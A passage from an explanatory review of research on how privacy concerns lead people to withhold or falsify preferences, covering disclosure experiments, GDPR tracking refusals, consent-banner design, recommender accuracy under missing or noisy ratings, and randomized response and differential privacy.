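1. Participants took a short survey that asked, among many other things, for their first name, their partner's name and the kind of restaurant they might like to visit. The software estimated their town from their internet connection.
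2. More than a week later, they began a second survey and received an advertisement for an invented restaurant-booking service, either on the screen or as a text message. For a random half, it used their name, their partner's name, their town and their favourite cuisine. The others saw a generic version.
3. They then answered 43 questions that became more and more personal. Each had a prominent "prefer not to say" option, and the researchers promised not to penalise anyone for using it.
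4. The researchers revealed that they had sent the advertisement, and asked participants which of their answers had been inaccurate.

The main analysis covers the 177 online participants who saw the advertisement and did not immediately suspect that it was part of the study. Roughly half of those who saw the personalised version said it had alarmed, disturbed or surprised them, compared with none of those who saw the generic version. One participant felt "almost threatened" by what the company knew.

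Yet across all the groups, people answered an average of 37.1 of the 43 questions and said that 36.6 of those answers were accurate. About 98% said whom they had voted for in 2016, 92% gave their salary, and 85% said how often they watched pornography, but only 15% gave their home address. People who had seen the personalised advertisement did not differ significantly from the others in how many questions they answered or how many of their answers they said were accurate.

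On average, participants who were free not to answer withheld about 14% of the answers and falsified only about 1% of those they gave. Some of the inaccurate answers may have been guesses rather than lies, since one of the questions with the most inaccurate answers asked for the date of the participant's mother's birthday.

This is evidence against the idea that one alarming advertisement makes people secretive, but the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each group in the main comparisons had between 42 and 49 people. An experiment of that size has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. In the text-message groups, the difference in accurate answers had a p-value of 0.08, close to the usual threshold of 0.05.

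Participants also had little reason to connect the advertisement with the people asking the questions. They blamed Google, Facebook or restaurant websites, and only one suspected the surveys. The experiment therefore tested whether misuse by one company makes people guarded with another. Someone who sees an alarming advertisement on Instagram knows which company runs the app and might become more careful there.

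Crowdworkers may be unusually open. In the main analysis, 82.5% of participants agreed that they trusted the study because they had found it on Prolific, which they wrongly believed vetted its researchers. Some needed the money, and all had signed up knowing that the study would ask for identifying information, which probably put off the most private people.

Hanson and colleagues suggest that two reactions may have cancelled out. The advertisement might have taught some people to be careful and convinced others that their data were already beyond their control. If so, some people would have started to withhold information even though the average effect was zero. A larger experiment could look for this by measuring whether the number of answers varied more from person to person, even if the average stayed the same.

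### How a recommender asks

Knijnenburg and Kobsa (2013), in *Making Decisions about Privacy*, studied a recommender's requests for data. They showed 493 people a mock-up of a service that would suggest phone apps, and kept 491 in the analysis. Participants believed their data would go to a company called Appy, but knew they wouldn't receive any recommendations.

The mock-up made 31 requests. Nineteen were for details such as age, income and interests, which people typed in or declined to give. The other 12 were for permission to use records of their behaviour, such as their location or purchases.

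| Request | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| News interests | 92.7% |
| How they browse the recommendations | 87.0% |
| Favourite sports | 86.8% |
| Political preferences | 86.4% |
| Household income | 74.2% |
| Web browsing | 48.3% |
| Email messages | 36.7% |
| Credit card purchases | 20.1% |

People were about as willing to let the service record how they used it as to state their tastes, but they objected to handing over records from the rest of their lives. This fits the interviews on the Chinese platform, where a user accepted that it would learn from her activity there. It also suggests that people may do the most to protect the kind of data that advertisers gather across many sites and shops.

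Some participants saw a message meant to justify each request. One version was a claim that answering would improve their recommendations by a certain percentage. The other three gave the percentage of other users who had agreed, how many users had received better recommendations after agreeing, or an explanation of what the service would do with the data. The researchers chose the percentages at random. A control group saw no messages.

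The messages backfired, and the control group disclosed the most. People who read that answering would improve their own recommendations rated the system one standard deviation more helpful. But the message also directly lowered their trust in the company by 0.9 standard deviations and their expected satisfaction by 1.0. Finding the system more helpful raised trust, so for most of the messages the overall change in trust was close to zero. Expected satisfaction still fell, and people who expected to be less satisfied disclosed less.

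A justification may remind people that there is something to worry about. In interviews with 17 people who tried a paper version, 11 treated a low percentage as a reason to refuse, while only five treated a high percentage as a reason to agree. Knijnenburg and Kobsa also cite an experiment by John and colleagues where people disclosed more to an unprofessional-looking website than to a professional-looking one. The professional design seems to have made them think about privacy, although the unprofessional-looking site was probably riskier.

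The order of the requests also affected disclosure. When the mock-up asked for personal facts first, people disclosed 0.3 standard deviations more of those facts but 0.9 standard deviations less of the behavioural data. They may have disclosed less in response to later requests because they were tired, or because they grew warier as the company learned more about them. Wariness seems more likely, because tiredness should have had a greater effect on personal facts, which often required typing, than on behavioural data, which took only a click to share.

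General privacy concern had a smaller association with disclosure. People who were one standard deviation more concerned disclosed 0.20 standard deviations less behavioural data and 0.13 less personal information. Changing the order of the questions shifted behavioural disclosure more than four times as much, although the order has nothing to do with how a company will use the answers. The researchers measured concern after people had answered 31 requests, which may also have influenced it.

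Knijnenburg and Kobsa did not check whether the answers were true, so a person who typed a false age counted as having disclosed it. If a better message had persuaded more people to answer, they could not have told whether the company had gained accurate information or only more false answers.

### Ratings, purchases and a sense of control

A platform might reduce privacy concern by giving people control over their data. Zhang, Wang and Jin, in *Privacy Concerns in Online Recommender Systems* (2014), asked 385 Amazon customers to imagine they had bought 26 products, from textbooks to HIV tests. They told a random half that customers could control how much of their information Amazon used for recommendations. They also randomly varied whether the recommendations would use purchase history (implicit feedback) or product ratings (explicit feedback). Participants rated their privacy concern about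 each product from 1 to 7.

| Products and data | Concern without control | Concern with control |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday products, purchase history | 2.40 | 1.91 |
| Everyday products, ratings | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| Sensitive products, both kinds of data | 3.97 | 3.49 |

For everyday products, control reduced concern about purchase histories but not about ratings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who rate a product have already decided to share their opinion, so an extra control adds little. For sensitive products, they found no clear difference between the two kinds of data. They suggest in their discussion that control can't ease worries about sensitive products, but this conflicts with their own results, which show a statistically significant fall in concern from 3.97 to 3.49.

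People's concern depended far more on the type of product than on the type of data. Average concern was 1.9 for a textbook, 3.2 for a book about depression and 4.6 for an HIV test. Overall, purchase histories did not worry people significantly more than ratings, though the researchers had expected them to. Switching a recommender from tracking purchases to asking for ratings might therefore leave users just as worried about the same products.

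Because Zhang and colleagues assigned control at random, their experiment is good evidence that offering people control reduces the concern they express. But the participants didn't buy, rate or disclose anything. Given the privacy paradox, a half-point drop in concern on a seven-point scale might not change how anyone rates items.

### What people did when likes counted

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recorded how people used it. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Everyone listened to randomly chosen songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each one. Because the songs never depended on what people did, any difference between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told each group.

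Before the second session, some participants read that the software would give more weight to likes and dislikes, others read that it would give more weight to how long they listened, and a third group received no new information. Separately, at the start, the researchers told a random half of all participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end. The other half believed they were helping to find out what people in general like.

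People who had read that likes mattered gave a like or dislike to an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who had read that listening time mattered. That is 1.8 times as many, although the paper's summary gives 1.9. Promising people recommendations also led them to like or dislike 3.6 more songs, skip three more within five seconds, and spend less time on each song.

People may give more likes without giving false ones. Suppose Ana enjoys 12 songs in each of two sessions. She might press the like button for all 12 in the first session, when she thinks it matters, and for only six in the second, when she thinks it doesn't. Every like would be honest, but a platform that compared the sessions could wrongly conclude that she enjoyed the second session half as much as the first. The experiment could not count false likes because the player had no independent record of what anyone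 enjoyed, but one participant admitted giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk.

Telling participants what the software took into account changed their likes about as much among people who expected no recommendations as among people who expected some. The researchers call this surprising. If participants were only steering their recommendations, the information should have mattered most to those who expected to receive some. Some participants may just have been giving the kind of information they thought the researchers wanted. The effect of promising recommendations is stronger evidence of strategic behaviour, because participants saw only one description of the study and couldn't easily guess what the other half had read.

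People seem to have given more likes and dislikes because they wanted better music recommendations. Among people who used music recommendation services more than once a week, the promise of recommendations led to 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with only 1.5 more among less frequent users. Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, but there is no obvious reason they would worry more about privacy.

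None of the randomized changes in this experiment involved a threat to privacy. The only evidence about hiding comes from a question at the end, which asked whether people ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described strategic behaviour on other platforms. That number is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the results had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of such behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall it.

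The paper quotes 16 comments from people who behave strategically, and only one is clearly about privacy. That person makes embarrassing searches in a private browsing window to avoid seeing related advertisements later. The other comments are mostly about getting more of one kind of content, avoiding too much of another, or stopping friends' tastes from affecting an account. If the quotations were representative, only about 3% of all participants would be hiding their tastes for privacy reasons. The researchers chose the quotations to illustrate themes, so the true share could be several times larger, but the 47% clearly does not measure privacy protection.

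The experiment shows that telling people in a sentence or two what a system records can change the data it receives, much as the models of strategic users predict. A notice saying that likes also determine advertisements might therefore change what people like, or at least what they say they like. Cen and colleagues did not test such a notice.

### From a threat to a false answer

These experiments randomly varied only parts of the process by which a privacy threat might lead to missing or false preferences.

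| What the researchers varied at random | What they measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which questions people had to answer (Ramokapane and colleagues) | Self-rated truthfulness | Between 1% and 74% of answers untruthful |
| An advertisement using the person's own data (Hanson and colleagues) | Answers given, and accuracy by the person's own account | No significant difference |
| Messages justifying requests (Knijnenburg and Kobsa) | Disclosure | Less disclosure with most messages |
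| Order of requests (Knijnenburg and Kobsa) | Disclosure | More of whatever came first |
| Control over data (Zhang and colleagues) | Stated concern | Less concern |
| A promise of recommendations (Cen and colleagues) | Likes, dislikes and skips | More of each |

The link between privacy concern and false answers is only a correlation. Ramokapane and colleagues chose the questions at random, so they can show that asking for a passport number produces more lies than asking for a favourite film. But neither they nor Lancelot Miltgen and Smith, who studied the phone company's form, made anyone more or less concerned about privacy. Someone who resents big companies may both worry about privacy and enjoy giving them false answers. Easing that person's worries would not necessarily make their answers more honest.

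Hanson and colleagues came closest to testing the whole process, but their questions were mostly about facts, such as salaries and birthdays. A platform could run a similar test on tastes. It could tell a random half of its new users that their ratings will help choose their advertisements, then ask everyone to rate the same films, letting them skip any. Random assignment would make the two groups' real tastes about the same, so the platform wouldn't need to know what anyone really likes.

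Suppose that 20% of users who see no notice give the poker drama four or five stars, but only 15% of those who see the notice do. The users who see the notice are probably withholding their opinions if the share who skip the rating is five points higher, and probably misreporting them if the share who give low ratings is higher instead. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the platform would need about 900 people in each group, which is more than twice as many in total as took part in the film-ticket study.

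## What missing and false preferences do to the data

Suppose a streaming service asks 1,000 users whether they like a documentary about compulsive gambling, and 200 of them do. If half of those 200 skip the question and everyone else answers honestly, the service counts 100 likes in 900 answers, or 11.1%. If the same 100 people instead say they dislike the film, it counts 100 likes in 1,000 answers, or 10%.

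People can also give false answers without trying to hide anything. If 20% of 1,000 users like a film but 15% of all users answer by tossing a coin, the 850 who answer truthfully report 170 likes and the coin-tossers add 75, so the service counts 24.5%. Random answers pull every result towards 50%, so the service overestimates tastes that fewer than half of users share and underestimates more common ones.

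### Why lies are harder to detect than silence

The service can see that 100 answers are blank, so it knows the true share is between 10%, if nobody who skipped the question likes the film, and 20%, if all of them do. If 100 people lie instead, the service has 1,000 complete answers and no sign that any are false, so it has no reason to suspect that the true share is twice its estimate.

A missing rating can be a sign that a user is hiding a taste only if the recommender asks everyone for a rating, because people normally leave films unrated for other reasons. A second record can sometimes expose a false rating, as when a user gives one star to a film they have watched three times. This doesn't work if the user is careful to watch the film elsewhere.

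Random answers are the easiest error to correct if the service knows how common they are. In this example, it would subtract the 7.5 percentage points that come from coin-tossers and divide the remaining 17 by 0.85 to get the true 20%. Some privacy methods deliberately add a known amount of noise and rely on this kind of correction.

Collecting more answers doesn't fix any of these errors. With 900 answers, the estimate of 11.1% has a margin of error of about two points. With 900,000 answers from a million users, the margin shrinks to less than 0.1 points, but the estimate is still 11.1%. *Choice Architecture, Privacy Valuations, and Selection Bias in Consumer Data* (Lin and Strulov-Shlain, 2024) cites a case in which large but unrepresentative samples overestimated COVID-19 vaccine uptake by 14 to 17 points, compared with a small representative sample.

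### What the errors do to recommendations

A recommender depends more on which tastes go together than on how popular each film is. Suppose 80% of people who like the gambling documentary also like a poker drama, compared with 10% of everyone else, and that all users are honest about the drama.

| How people answer about the documentary | Recorded share who like it | Share of recorded fans who like the drama | Share of recorded non-fans who like the drama |
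|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Half the fans skip the question | 11.1% | 80% | 10% |
| Half the fans deny liking it | 10% | 80% | 17.8% |
| 15% of all users answer at random | 24.5% | 62.9% | 11.4% |

When fans stay silent, the recommender has half as many examples to learn from, but those examples are still correct. Lying causes it to misclassify 100 fans, which makes the link between the documentary and the poker drama look weaker than it is. Random answers also make the link look weaker, because they mix people who don't care for the documentary in with its fans.

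Silence is this harmless only if the fans who stay silent have the same tastes as those who speak up. Suppose that 100 of the fans gamble and all like the poker drama, while the other 100 just enjoy good journalism and only 60% of them like the drama. If only the gamblers stay silent, the recorded link falls from 80% to 60%. This is selection bias, and the service can't detect it from the answers it has.

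The people who supply ratings can affect which products succeed. Lin and Strulov-Shlain describe research on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products. Gender bias in the votes distorted predictions of products' appeal, and as a result, products aimed at women grew 45% less than those aimed at men.

### When travellers could refuse tracking

In May 2018, the GDPR began requiring websites to get consent before tracking people in the EU. Some people already protected their privacy by deleting cookies, browsing in private mode or using blockers that kept changing their identifiers. These methods create false data, because one person who visits five times looks like five people who each visited once. After the law took effect, the same people could refuse tracking, which removed them from the data. The change offers a rare chance to compare the effects of false and missing data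 in a working business.

*The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2022) studied a company that works with many of the largest online travel agencies. The company predicts whether each visitor will buy from the site they are on, and shows rival agencies' advertisements to visitors who seem unlikely to. The researchers compared travel sites in five countries covered by the law with sites in the United States, Canada and Russia, from six weeks before the law took effect to eight weeks after.

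| What the company recorded | Change due to the law |
|---|---|
| Cookies | −12.5% |
| Searches | −10.7% |
| Share of cookies that reappeared four weeks later | about +8% |
| Clicks on advertisements | −13.5% |
| Advertisers' average bid | about +12% |
| Advertising revenue | about −17% (could be chance) |

The company lost data but could track the remaining people for longer. Advertisers' bids also rose, which is evidence against the explanation that loyal customers were more willing to consent than occasional visitors. Loyal customers are poor targets for rival agencies' advertisements, so under that explanation bids should have fallen.

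A better explanation for the higher bids is that people who had been disguising themselves from trackers began refusing tracking instead. Suppose five people click on an advertisement and three of them buy, including Ben. Ben's blocker changes his identifier between the click and the purchase, so the advertiser can't connect the two. It sees two sales from five clicks, or 40%, when the true rate is 60%. If Ben refuses tracking instead, the company shows him no advertisement, so his click is missing from the data too. The advertiser then sees two sales from four clicks, or 50%, and has reason to bid more.

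Two details support this explanation. Bids rose gradually, as they would if advertisers were slowly noticing better results. A sudden shortage of people to advertise to should have raised them at once. On one large website, the researchers also used a statistical model to detect people with changing identifiers, and found them before the law but not after it. Real search histories were slightly longer after the law, according to the same model, which suggests that loyal customers were also somewhat more willing to consent. Aridor and colleagues caution that their evidence on the cause is not conclusive.

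The company could not have fixed its old records by deleting everyone who appeared only once, because many of those people were real. The false identities therefore made it harder to predict what honest visitors would do. After the law, the company did not get significantly worse at telling buyers from non-buyers, and may have improved slightly, even though it had less data.

This result is encouraging for businesses that lose data through refusals, but it covers only people who did not refuse. The company shows no advertisements to people who refuse, so it never has to predict what they want. A film recommender still has to suggest films to them, and its suggestions may be poor.

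The 12.5% fall in cookies does not measure the share of people who refused. That share may be smaller, because someone whose blocker had created ten identifiers would account for ten lost cookies. But some websites had not yet complied with the law, so the share might have been larger if every site had asked.

The study shows false identities rather than false tastes, but some people may hide their identity for a reason close to the fear of exploitation. Many travellers believe, rightly or wrongly, that websites use cookies to raise fares for people who keep searching, and Aridor and colleagues mention this belief as a possible reason for hiding.

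### Refusals depend on how companies ask

Few people refuse tracking when they have to go looking for the option. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023) cites research which found that only 0.23% of advertisements went to people who had opted out of targeted advertising through AdChoices, an American industry programme. But asking people directly doesn't always produce more refusals. The paper also describes a study by De Matos and Adjerid in which the share of people who gave no consent fell from 43% to 28% after a company asked for it in the way the GDPR requires.

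Apple requires iPhone apps to show a tracking prompt that asks permission before they share data with other companies. Lin and Strulov-Shlain note that many apps first show their own screen encouraging people to agree. If someone refuses, the app doesn't get an identifier that would link their activity across apps, but it can still record what they do inside it. Refusal rates therefore show how much data advertisers lose, but they are weak evidence of whether an app's own recommendations are based on honest preferences.

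Opting out doesn't always stop data collection. *Opted Out, Yet Tracked* (2022) found that in many cases companies kept collecting and sharing data about people who had opted out under European or Californian law, and that several advertising platforms ignored people's choices. Counting refusals can therefore exaggerate the amount of missing data. Aridor and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the data that reached the company.

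*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2026) reports a field experiment with cookie banners that hid options behind extra clicks, changed their order or highlighted some of them in colour. It found that the effort of making a choice affects data sharing more than people's own preferences do. If people mostly click whatever is easiest, those who refuse may not have unusual secrets, and losing their data may barely distort the record of sensitive tastes. But the loss can still distort the data if some kinds of people are more easily steered than others.

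### How a request can collect more data and more bias

Lin and Strulov-Shlain tested who is easily steered. They asked 5,028 Facebook users how much money they would want for sharing five kinds of data with researchers and advertisers, including their posts, likes and lists of friends. The researchers set up the payments so that people did best by naming their true price. They also varied two features of the request at random:

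- **The default:** the form assumed that people would share, assumed that they would not, or made them choose.
- **The first prices on offer:** these ran from $0 to $50 for some people and from $50 to $100 for others.

People wanted $54 on average for each kind of data, counting every price above $100 as $100. People who first saw the lower prices asked for 37% less than those who first saw the higher ones. People asked for 22% more when the default was not to share than when it was to share. Neither the prices they saw first nor the default changed what would happen to the data.

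The people who asked for the least were more often young, poor and less educated, and more likely to click on advertisements. The same kinds of people tended to respond most to the design of the request. A company that picks the design that gets the most people to agree can therefore collect even more data from groups that were already overrepresented.

Suppose a platform has 500 younger and 500 older users, and 30% of the younger users and 10% of the older users like the gambling documentary. The true share among all users is 20%.

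| Request | Younger users who share | Older users who share | Recorded share who like the documentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 250 | 200 | 21.1% |
| Pushy | 400 | 250 | 22.3% |

The pushy request collects 44% more data but gives a less accurate answer. If the platform knows everyone's age, it can correct this by giving each age group its proper weight. Lin's *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* tests two ways for companies to correct the bias that arises when privacy-minded people withhold data, and finds that both can work well for drawing conclusions about a population. But weighting by age would not help if older gamblers refuse and other older people agree, because the platform would then be giving extra weight to older people who don't gamble.

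Lin and Strulov-Shlain estimate that a company can reduce bias while losing little data. It should not use the design that collects the most if it values a 10% cut in bias more than a 0.36% increase in the amount of data. The choice of design matters most when few people agree to share their data, because there is less room for bias when nearly everyone does. Yet firms that help websites design consent banners advertise higher rates of agreement rather than more representative data.

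Lin and Strulov-Shlain present the experiment as showing how design can cause bias, not as measuring how large that bias is on real websites. Few sites offer cash for data, and people give a cookie banner much less thought than a list of prices. The experiment also measured bias in who shares data but not in what people like, so it can't show how much worse recommendations would be.

### What happened when Alibaba ignored personal data

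Alibaba measured the effect on recommendations directly in an experiment with 555,800 customers. To simulate a strict privacy law, it stopped using personal data to choose home-page recommendations for a random group of them. *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, reports the results.

Clicks fell by 75.3% and the value of sales by 81.1%, according to CKGSB, the Chinese business school where Sun teaches. The number of different products that customers saw dropped from about 4 million to about 280,000. Without personal data, the software could do little more than show everyone similar products. The losses were greatest for sellers of niche products and for customers who had the most to gain from online shopping.

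The experiment is strong evidence that Alibaba's recommendations depend on personal data, because the company assigned customers at random. But the 81.1% figure is a poor estimate of Alibaba's total losses. The experiment changed only the home page, so customers could still search for what they wanted. Under a real law, Alibaba would also have time to redesign the page, perhaps to ask customers what they were looking for.

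The experiment also removed everything at once, but a person who hides a few tastes leaves the rest of their record intact. If Ben has rated 100 films and hides his ratings of the three about gambling, the recommender can still learn that he likes slow thrillers. His recommendations might hardly change, except that he would see fewer films about gambling, which may be what he wants.

The experiment also could not show how one customer's withholding data affects other customers, because Alibaba still had everyone's records and could use them for customers outside the group. If half of all customers withheld their data, even those who shared everything would get worse recommendations, because the software would have fewer similar people to learn from. Researchers have mostly studied that effect by deleting ratings from existing datasets.

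### Deleting and falsifying ratings on purpose

In these tests, researchers treat existing ratings as true. They set some aside, delete or alter some of the others, and check how well a recommender predicts the ones they set aside. They often measure accuracy with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared prediction error. A lower RMSE is better, and squaring makes large errors count for more than small ones.

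In *How Much Are You Willing to Share?* (2018), Dareddy, Cho and two colleagues compared several kinds of missing and false data using 100,000 ratings from MovieLens.

| What the recommender had to work with | RMSE, in stars |
|---|---|
| All the ratings | 0.892 |
| All but about 17% | 0.906 |
| About half | 0.921 |
| Each user's own ratings and nobody else's | 0.963 |
| Profiles with other people's ratings mixed in | 1.14 to 1.16 |
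| Profiles with invented ratings, shared between users | 1.13 |

Losing half the ratings raised the error by only 3%, but it removed about 40% of the improvement that comes from learning from other users. A recommender that learns nothing from others, and in effect predicts that each person will give every film their usual rating, gets an RMSE of 0.963. Learning from others lowers this by only 0.071 stars, even with all the data. Withholding 17% of the ratings removed about a fifth of this improvement.

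The false ratings did far more damage. In this test, both methods of disguising ratings produced larger errors than ignoring other people's ratings altogether. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the number of false ratings did not match the number of missing ones, and the prediction methods also differed. The researchers were also promoting their own system, which lets users withhold ratings, over systems that disguise them.

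Other tests have found false ratings much less harmful. *Privacy Aspects of Recommender Systems* (Friedman, Knijnenburg and colleagues, 2015) reviews several, beginning with work by Polat and Du. They added random amounts to people's ratings, and their recommender remained reasonably accurate. The noise had less effect as the number of users and films grew.

Random errors do less harm in a large system because they partly cancel out. Suppose 100 people rate a film and each rating is off by about one star, upwards or downwards at random. The average will typically be off by 0.1 stars, and with 10,000 people by 0.01. But if 20% of the people hide that they loved the film by giving it one star instead of five, the average falls by 0.8 stars, whether 100 people rate it or 10,000.

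### Which ratings people would change

Someone with a taste to hide would choose which ratings to change. Berkovsky and colleagues, whose work Friedman and colleagues also review, tried five ways of altering ratings, applying each to moderate ratings, which are close to the average, and to extreme ones. Altering the extreme ratings reduced accuracy more, because they carry more information about a person's tastes. For example, we learn more about Ana if she gives a film five stars than if she gives it three.

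Users also regarded their extreme ratings as the most sensitive. If people falsify what they consider sensitive, they will tend to change the ratings that are most useful to the recommender. Tests that alter ratings at random therefore probably underestimate the damage done by each deliberate lie. The software agents in Halkidi and Koutsopoulos's model move ratings towards the middle of the scale, which would destroy the information in extreme ratings.

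The tests of missing ratings have a similar weakness. In Dareddy and Cho's test, some films were more likely than others to lose ratings, but people who loved a film were no more likely to withhold their rating than people who hated it. Ratings missing in this way don't distort a film's popularity. If a random tenth of the 1,000 users had skipped the question about the gambling documentary, the service would have counted about 180 likes in 900 answers, the correct 20%.

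These datasets also contain only the ratings people chose to give. If a MovieLens user never rated a film about gambling for fear of what the rating might reveal, that rating was missing before researchers deleted any. The tests therefore measure the harm from further withholding and can't recover what people had already held back.

That amount could be large, though privacy is only one reason for it. In a survey of 74 mostly young people by Dareddy, Cho and their colleagues, 57% said they never rated anything on any platform. About 48% said they sometimes hesitated to rate because they didn't want to share their opinion publicly or didn't trust the platform. The 48% overstates distrust of platforms, because someone who would rather not argue with strangers about a film may still be happy for the platform to know their opinion.

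### Who gets worse recommendations

Average error hides differences between users. Kowald found that people with little interest in popular items already get less accurate recommendations than people who like them. Missing data are likely to widen that gap.

Suppose a prediction for a mainstream viewer draws on 10,000 similar people and a prediction for Chloe, who has niche tastes, draws on 10. If individual ratings vary by about one star, the average of 10,000 is typically off by 0.01 stars and the average of 10 by 0.32. If half of the similar people stop sharing their ratings, the errors grow to 0.014 and 0.45. Both grow by the same proportion, but the change is too small for the mainstream viewer to notice. A single liar would also distort Chloe's predictions more, because that person makes up a tenth of her group.

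Alibaba's results fit this pattern, since niche sellers lost the most when the software stopped using personal data. People with unusual tastes may also have the most reason to hide them. If so, honest data would be scarcest for the people whose recommendations depend most on others like them being honest.

Random false ratings can have the opposite effect on variety. *Robustness of privacy-preserving collaborative recommenders against popularity bias problem* (Gulsoy and colleagues, 2023) tested ten recommendation methods on ratings of films, books and local businesses. The study created four types of user, from people who did not care about privacy to people who would share only heavily disguised ratings. The disguise added noise to real ratings and also made up ratings for items the user had never rated.

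Privacy-minded users got more varied and novel recommendations, and the method favoured popular items less, probably because invented ratings give obscure items some of the attention that usually goes to hits. Gulsoy and colleagues call the loss of accuracy tolerable. But a random list of films would also be varied and novel, so to find out whether users with unusual tastes benefited, a researcher would have to ask them whether they liked their recommendations.

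### Real silence and invented lies

Studies of working businesses and tests on rating data have opposite weaknesses. Aridor and colleagues observed real people withholding data, but they could not see what those people liked, and the only false information they could study was false identities. Researchers who alter ratings know which ones are false, but they have to guess which ones people would falsify.

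The guess matters a great deal, even when lies are rare, because the same rate of lying can make a film look either less or more popular than it is. In the experiment with the film-ticket form, 3.2% of answers about favourite films, songs and the like were untruthful. Suppose 32 of the 1,000 answers about the gambling documentary are false, at the same rate. If all the false answers come from fans who deny liking it, the service records 16.8% instead of 20%. If 32 people picked at random say the opposite of what they think, it records about 21.9%.

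Researchers could measure how people hide their preferences instead of guessing. They could ask a platform's users to rate a set of films confidentially, compare the answers with those users' ratings on the platform, and record which ratings were missing or different. They could then delete and alter ratings in a large dataset in the same proportions. The result would probably still understate the problem, because some people would hide their tastes from the researchers too.

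## Whether privacy protection brings back truthful answers

If people lie about their tastes because they fear what a platform will do with the answers, they should be more honest when the platform can't tell what any one person really thinks. Survey researchers have tested versions of this idea since 1965, when Warner's *Randomized Response* proposed using chance to disguise each person's answer.

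### How a coin hides an answer

Bogomolny's *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* describes a version that needs only a coin. Suppose the streaming service asks 1,000 users whether they like the documentary about compulsive gambling. Each user tosses a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails, whatever they think of the film.

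Suppose 350 people say yes. About 500 people got tails on the first toss, and about 250 of them said yes by chance. The other 100 yeses came from the 500 people who answered truthfully, so the service estimates that 20% of users like the film. The general formula is

estimated share = 2 × (share who say yes − 0.25)

The service can't tell which yeses are true. A fan of the film says yes with probability 75%, and anyone else with probability 25%. If Ben says yes, the probability that he is a fan rises from 20% to 43%, so he is probably still not a fan.

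The disguise makes the estimate less precise. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is 3.0 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,000 people had answered a direct question honestly. That is about 2.4 times as large, so the service would need nearly six times as many people to get the same precision.

With 1,000 users, the coins give a more accurate estimate than a direct question if more than about one in seven fans would lie when asked directly. With more users, that threshold is lower.

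Warner's original design used a spinner instead of coins, and the researcher could set how often it produced a true answer. People have no protection if answers are always true, and the researcher learns nothing if they are true only half the time. Warner expected people to cooperate more as the protection grew, but called this an empirical question.

### Randomising answers on a phone

Differential privacy turns this kind of protection into a mathematical guarantee. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, give the standard definition. Take any two databases that differ in only one person's data, and any set of possible outputs. A system is differentially private if

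probability with one database ≤ e^ε × probability with the other + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection. With the coins, a fan is three times as likely as anyone else to say yes, so e^ε is 3, ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero.

A company can apply differential privacy in two main ways. In the central model, it collects everyone's true data and adds noise to the statistics it releases, as the US Census Bureau does. In the local model, each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, so the true answer is hidden even from the company that asked for it. Google and Apple have used the local model to study how people use their browsers.

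The protection weakens as answers accumulate. If anyone who likes one of three gambling films likes them all, and Ben's phone sends a separately randomised yes for each, the probability that he is a fan rises from 20% to 87%. His phone could add more noise to each answer, but that would make the data less useful.

Adding noise to protect privacy harms personal recommendations more than it harms statistics. The service can correct its estimate of a film's popularity for the noise, but it can't work out which of a particular user's answers are false. Kowald reduces this harm in collaborative filtering by reusing the same neighbours for many recommendations, so that fewer users' data need added noise.

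### Whether people answer more honestly

The best tests ask people about something the researchers can check. Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues (2004), in *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research*, found six such studies, all of people known to have the trait or history they were asked about. On average, 38% falsely denied it under randomised response, compared with 49% under other methods.

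That gap probably overstates the benefit. The 49% matches a simple average of the results for four other methods, three of which were each used in only one study. For face-to-face interviews, which five of the studies used, the figure was 42%. In two of those five, people lied slightly or substantially less face to face than under randomised response.

Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analysed 32 studies that compared methods when the true answers were unknown. Randomised response tended to produce more admissions than the other methods. The difference was close to zero for the least sensitive topics and grew with sensitivity. Fewer than 2% of people in the film-ticket experiment lied about their favourite film, so privacy protection may have little dishonesty to remove from answers to most questions about taste.

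A 2011 Mississippi referendum on an anti-abortion amendment provided a more favourable test. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose the amendment, but 58% voted against it. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later surveyed people who had voted in 19 counties where they expected the question to be especially sensitive. Direct questions underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 percentage points in most of these counties. Randomised response came much closer, with as little as a tenth of the bias. However, the researchers could check the answers only against county totals, so they couldn't tell whether any particular person had answered truthfully.

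In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann had more than 6,000 online workers play a dice game in which they could win $2, then asked them whether they had cheated. In one version, players privately predicted a roll and reported whether they had been right. About a quarter cheated, judging by how far reported wins exceeded the number expected by chance. Only 10% of the cheaters admitted it when asked directly, and two standard forms of randomised response did not significantly increase that share.

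A newer form, the crosswise model, seemed to do better. It pairs a sensitive question, such as whether the person cheated, with a harmless one, like whether their mother was born in January or February. People say only whether their two answers are the same or different. Because researchers know how common such birthdays are, they can estimate the share of people who cheated.

With this method, 28% of the cheats in effect admitted cheating, but so did about 11% of the honest players. Honest players outnumbered cheats three to one, so they accounted for more than half of the recorded cheating. The overall estimate of 15% was closer to the truth than the direct question's estimate of under 5%, but largely because of these false admissions.

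In the other version of the game, players could guess that the software had recorded their rolls. About 70% of cheats confessed when asked directly. The share was lower with all three indirect methods, although the differences could be due to chance. Höglinger and Jann suggest that disguising answers may also give people a safe way to lie.

### When people ignore the coin

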